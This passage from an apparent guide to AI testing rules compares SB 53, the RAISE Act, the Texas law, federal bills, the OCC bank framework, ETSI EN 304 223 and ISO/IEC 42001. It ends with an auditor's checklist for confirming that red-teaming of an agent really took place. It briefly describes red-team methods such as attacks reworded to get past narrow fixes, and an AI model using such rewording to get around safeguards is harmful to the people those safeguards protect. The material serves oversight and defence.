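California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both rely on publication. Most of their duties apply to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

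| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Published in advance | A safety framework that covers capability thresholds, risk assessment and the use of outside evaluators | Much the same |
| Published with a new model | A summary of the risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played | Much the same |
| Required test method | None | None |
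| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced most of the bill with text close to California's.

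Under SB 53, a developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose one developer promises to have outside experts attack every new model for a month, and another promises a two-day internal review. If both spend a week testing, the first breaks the law and the second exceeds its promise. The law therefore penalizes developers more readily for breaking their promises than for testing poorly. Its supporters can answer that publication lets customers and journalists compare the promises, and that a legislature would struggle to keep a prescribed method up to date.

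Both laws also define catastrophic harm narrowly. The harm must come from a "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A model that helped someone kill 60 people in one attack could qualify, but a chatbot whose dosing advice killed 60 customers over a year probably wouldn't.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, prohibits a short list of uses, such as AI intended to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing or red-teaming. Discovering the violation through an internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework.

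It is hard to tell what "substantially complies" means for a document with 212 optional actions and no minimum. A company that had recorded, with reasons, whether each action was done, assigned to a supplier or irrelevant would have a much better argument than one that had merely adopted the profile in a board resolution. NIST could also change the terms of the Texas defence by revising the profile, because the defence refers to the latest version.

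Illinois has gone further on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*, a guide to frontier AI laws.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The audit commitments that six technology companies made at the White House in September are voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired at the deadline could therefore start a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

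Congress has three proposals before it, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before release |
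| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would come too late for any model now in testing.

### A bank examiner's questions

A supervisor can ask for tests without a new law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework on 4 November 2026 for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The framework filled a gap because, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out, the model risk guidance that bank regulators revised in April excluded generative AI and agents.

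The OCC's AI supervisory framework has 16 components in six groups. One group, "Assurance", covers evidence that a bank's controls keep working, and includes testing, documentation, suppliers and internal audit. For testing, the framework mentions red-teaming, other adversarial tests and the use of AI models as graders, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that one validation before launch may not be enough.

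The OCC bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong. In its example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. By the same reasoning, the pharmacy's refund agent would need stronger controls than a more capable chatbot that can't touch money or records.

Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the framework's most useful suggestion for testers, which is that a bank could describe a system's limits "in terms that can be tested". A tester can check the rule that an agent never moves more than $500 without a person's approval by asking it to move $501, but can't check whether the agent "handles payments responsibly". An action outside the limits may count as a control failure even if its result looks reasonable.

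The OCC's framework sets no sample size, pass mark or enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Still, a bank that can't answer an examiner's questions about testing may have trouble showing that it meets its existing duties to manage risk. Banks will probably ask their suppliers the same questions. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* lists the right to test a supplier's system among the contract terms that banks should consider. If the pharmacy chain's supplier also sells to banks, the supplier may already have to prepare evidence of testing, and the chain can ask for it too.

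### "Shall" and "should" in ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, is a European standard that requires some security testing of AI. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. In such standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so an organisation can ignore a "should" and still claim to conform.

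| Provision on testing | Wording |
|---|---|
| The developer tests everything it releases as part of a security assessment | Shall |
| The organisation that deploys a system tests it first, with the developer's support | Shall |
| Anyone planning to use a released model runs its evaluations again | Shall |
| Security testers are independent and have skills relevant to the system | Should |
| The developer shares its findings with the organisation that deploys the system | Should |
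| The developer treats a major update as a new version and tests it again | Should |

A supplier could meet the requirements in this table while having its own engineers test the pharmacy's agent, keeping the results to itself and skipping new tests after a major update. The pharmacy chain can rule this out by changing each "should" to "shall" in its contract. It would also have to specify how long the testers work and what counts as a failure, because the standard doesn't.

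ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The deadline did not apply to companies. The catalogue entry for the Estonian version, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, so the standard doesn't appear to bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It also covers only security, so a supplier could meet every provision even if its chatbot gave fatal advice when a customer misspelled a question. A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess conformity.

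### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

A supplier might answer the hospital's questions by sending an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certification body examines the documents, interviews staff and checks whether staff follow the procedures. It normally returns every year for a shorter audit and repeats the full one after three years.

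The certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody is responsible for AI risk, that the organisation records problems and that managers review them. It doesn't show that any model passed a test. The standard calls for the organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems, but lets it choose the methods and pass marks. If the supplier accepted serious errors in up to 3% of discharge summaries, and measured and recorded a rate of 2%, it could keep its certificate even though the tool would almost certainly fail the hospital's own test.

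A certificate may also cover only one office or product line, and the hospital's tool may come from another. The hospital should ask for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls from the standard that the supplier uses and its reasons for leaving out others. It should then ask for the test results.

A certificate still saves buyers work. A buyer with 40 suppliers can't examine all their procedures, and a supplier with no settled way to record failures probably can't produce good test evidence. The hospital could reasonably use certification to shorten its list of suppliers, then spend its time on the tests.

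### An auditor's checklist

An auditor needs more than the final report to check whether testing happened, even if the report includes all the details described earlier. The table lists what to ask for, using the pharmacy's agent as the example.

| Evidence | How to check it | Sign that the testing was for show |
|---|---|---|
| The signed plan | Compare its date in the document system with the date of the first test | The pass mark appeared after the results |
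| Version records | Match the tested model, instructions, filter and tools with those now in use | The team tested an older version or a stricter filter |
| The log of every attempt | Compare it with the computing bill and the testers' hours | The supplier paid for 5,000 conversations but reported 1,000 |
| Transcripts | Choose them at random from the log | The supplier offers only its own selection |
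| The testers' contracts | Find out who paid them and who could edit their report | The engineers who built the agent tested it, or the supplier could delete findings |
| Checks on the grader | Have someone grade a sample again without seeing the first verdict | Nobody ever compared the AI grader with a person |
| A run with the safeguards off | See whether the attacks work then | The attacks fail with or without the filter |
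| Fixes and retests | Repeat old attacks in new words | A fix blocks only the original poem |
| The release decision | Read the minutes and ask who could have said no | The board announced the launch date and approved the agent before it saw the results |
| Tests since launch | Compare their dates with the supplier's list of changes | The latest test is older than the latest major update |

The auditor doesn't have to read everything. If 5% of the entries in the log lack a transcript or have the wrong grade, a random 60 entries will include at least one of them with a probability of

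1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Finding one bad entry doesn't prove bad faith, but it is a good reason to take a larger sample.

The auditor can test the red team as well. Suppose an engineer hides ten flaws in a copy of the agent without telling the testers, and they find eight of them along with four real flaws. If the real flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the agent probably has around 4 / 0.8 = 5 real flaws, so the team has missed about one. If the team finds the same four real flaws but only two of the planted ones, the estimate rises to 4 / 0.2 = 20, with 16 still undiscovered. These estimates are rough because the numbers are small, and real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Still, if a team misses eight of ten planted flaws, its results give little assurance that it has found most of the real ones.

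No sign in the table is conclusive by itself. A small company may have tested carefully but kept poor records, and a well-designed agent may withstand a serious attack. Good paperwork is weaker evidence than it used to be, because an AI model can write a convincing test plan in a minute. The auditor should therefore give more weight to records that the supplier can't easily rewrite, such as invoices from a computing company or time sheets from an outside firm.

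Some suppliers will refuse to hand over working attacks, often for good reason. The auditor can offer to read them at the supplier's office under a confidentiality agreement. If time is short, the best single check is to choose ten attempts from the log and watch the supplier repeat them on a copy of the agent customers are using that day.
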